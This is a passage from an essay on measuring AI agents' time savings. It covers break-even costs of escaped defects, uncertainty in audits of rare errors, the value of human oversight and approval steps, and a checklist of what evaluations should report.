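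Sorting defects by severity helps. In the pull request example, the author, reviewer and later colleague together save 45 minutes per change, but there are three extra defects per hundred changes. Suppose 2.9 of these are minor and take two hours each to deal with, while 0.1 is serious. The minor defects use up about 3.5 minutes of the saving per change. Dividing the remaining 41.5 minutes by 0.001 serious defects per change gives a break-even point of about 690 hours of work per serious defect. A team may not know exactly what a leak of customers' billing data would cost, but it can probably say whether it would cost more than 690 hours of work.

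Audits of rare errors are also imprecise. If the true increase in defects could be anywhere from one to five per hundred, the break-even time for a defect of average severity ranges from 75 hours down to 15. Evaluators should report that range. They should count some harms, such as an injury to a patient, separately instead of converting them into minutes.

### Oversight worth its time

An evaluator who counts every minute of human time against an agent may encourage developers to build agents that never stop to ask, because the easiest way to reduce oversight time is to remove the chance to intervene. But the people in the aquarium study changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw a result, and an agent that asked them early could have prevented a wasted attempt.

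Reporting defects alongside time shows some of the value of oversight. If an approval step takes ten minutes per task and prevents two escaped defects per hundred tasks, it saves time whenever a defect takes more than 500 minutes to deal with. At the 20 hours per defect in the pull request example, each ten-minute approval saves 24 minutes on average. Under Wang and colleagues' definition of steerability, an agent also gets credit for responding well when a user steps in, and the intervention isn't treated as a failure.

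Slower work can also be better. Lijo includes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning. The AI would fail an evaluation that measured only time. The trial did not report quality as an error rate, so nobody can calculate a break-even cost from the published results.

Other benefits of oversight would not appear in either number. A programmer who reads an agent's code may be able to repair it next month, and a doctor who reviews a note may remember the patient better. Evaluators could look for these benefits later, for example by asking people to explain or modify the work. In the meantime, they should list oversight separately from repair, so that readers don't assume all of it is waste.

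### What an evaluation should report

Lijo offers a ten-point checklist for studies of time saved. A shorter list, extended to the other people who take on work, could include:

- the tasks, the people and the model version, and how much specifying the evaluators did in advance
- measured minutes with and without AI for each person affected, including time spent on rejected outputs
- separate times for specifying, waiting, oversight, checking and repair
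- escaped defects by severity, from a blind audit of finished work done with and without AI
- the break-even defect cost, whenever AI makes work faster but worse or slower but better
- how often the judges agree, and how often they accept human work
- the cost of running the model, in money
- how long the evaluators followed the work after handover, and whose time they did not measure
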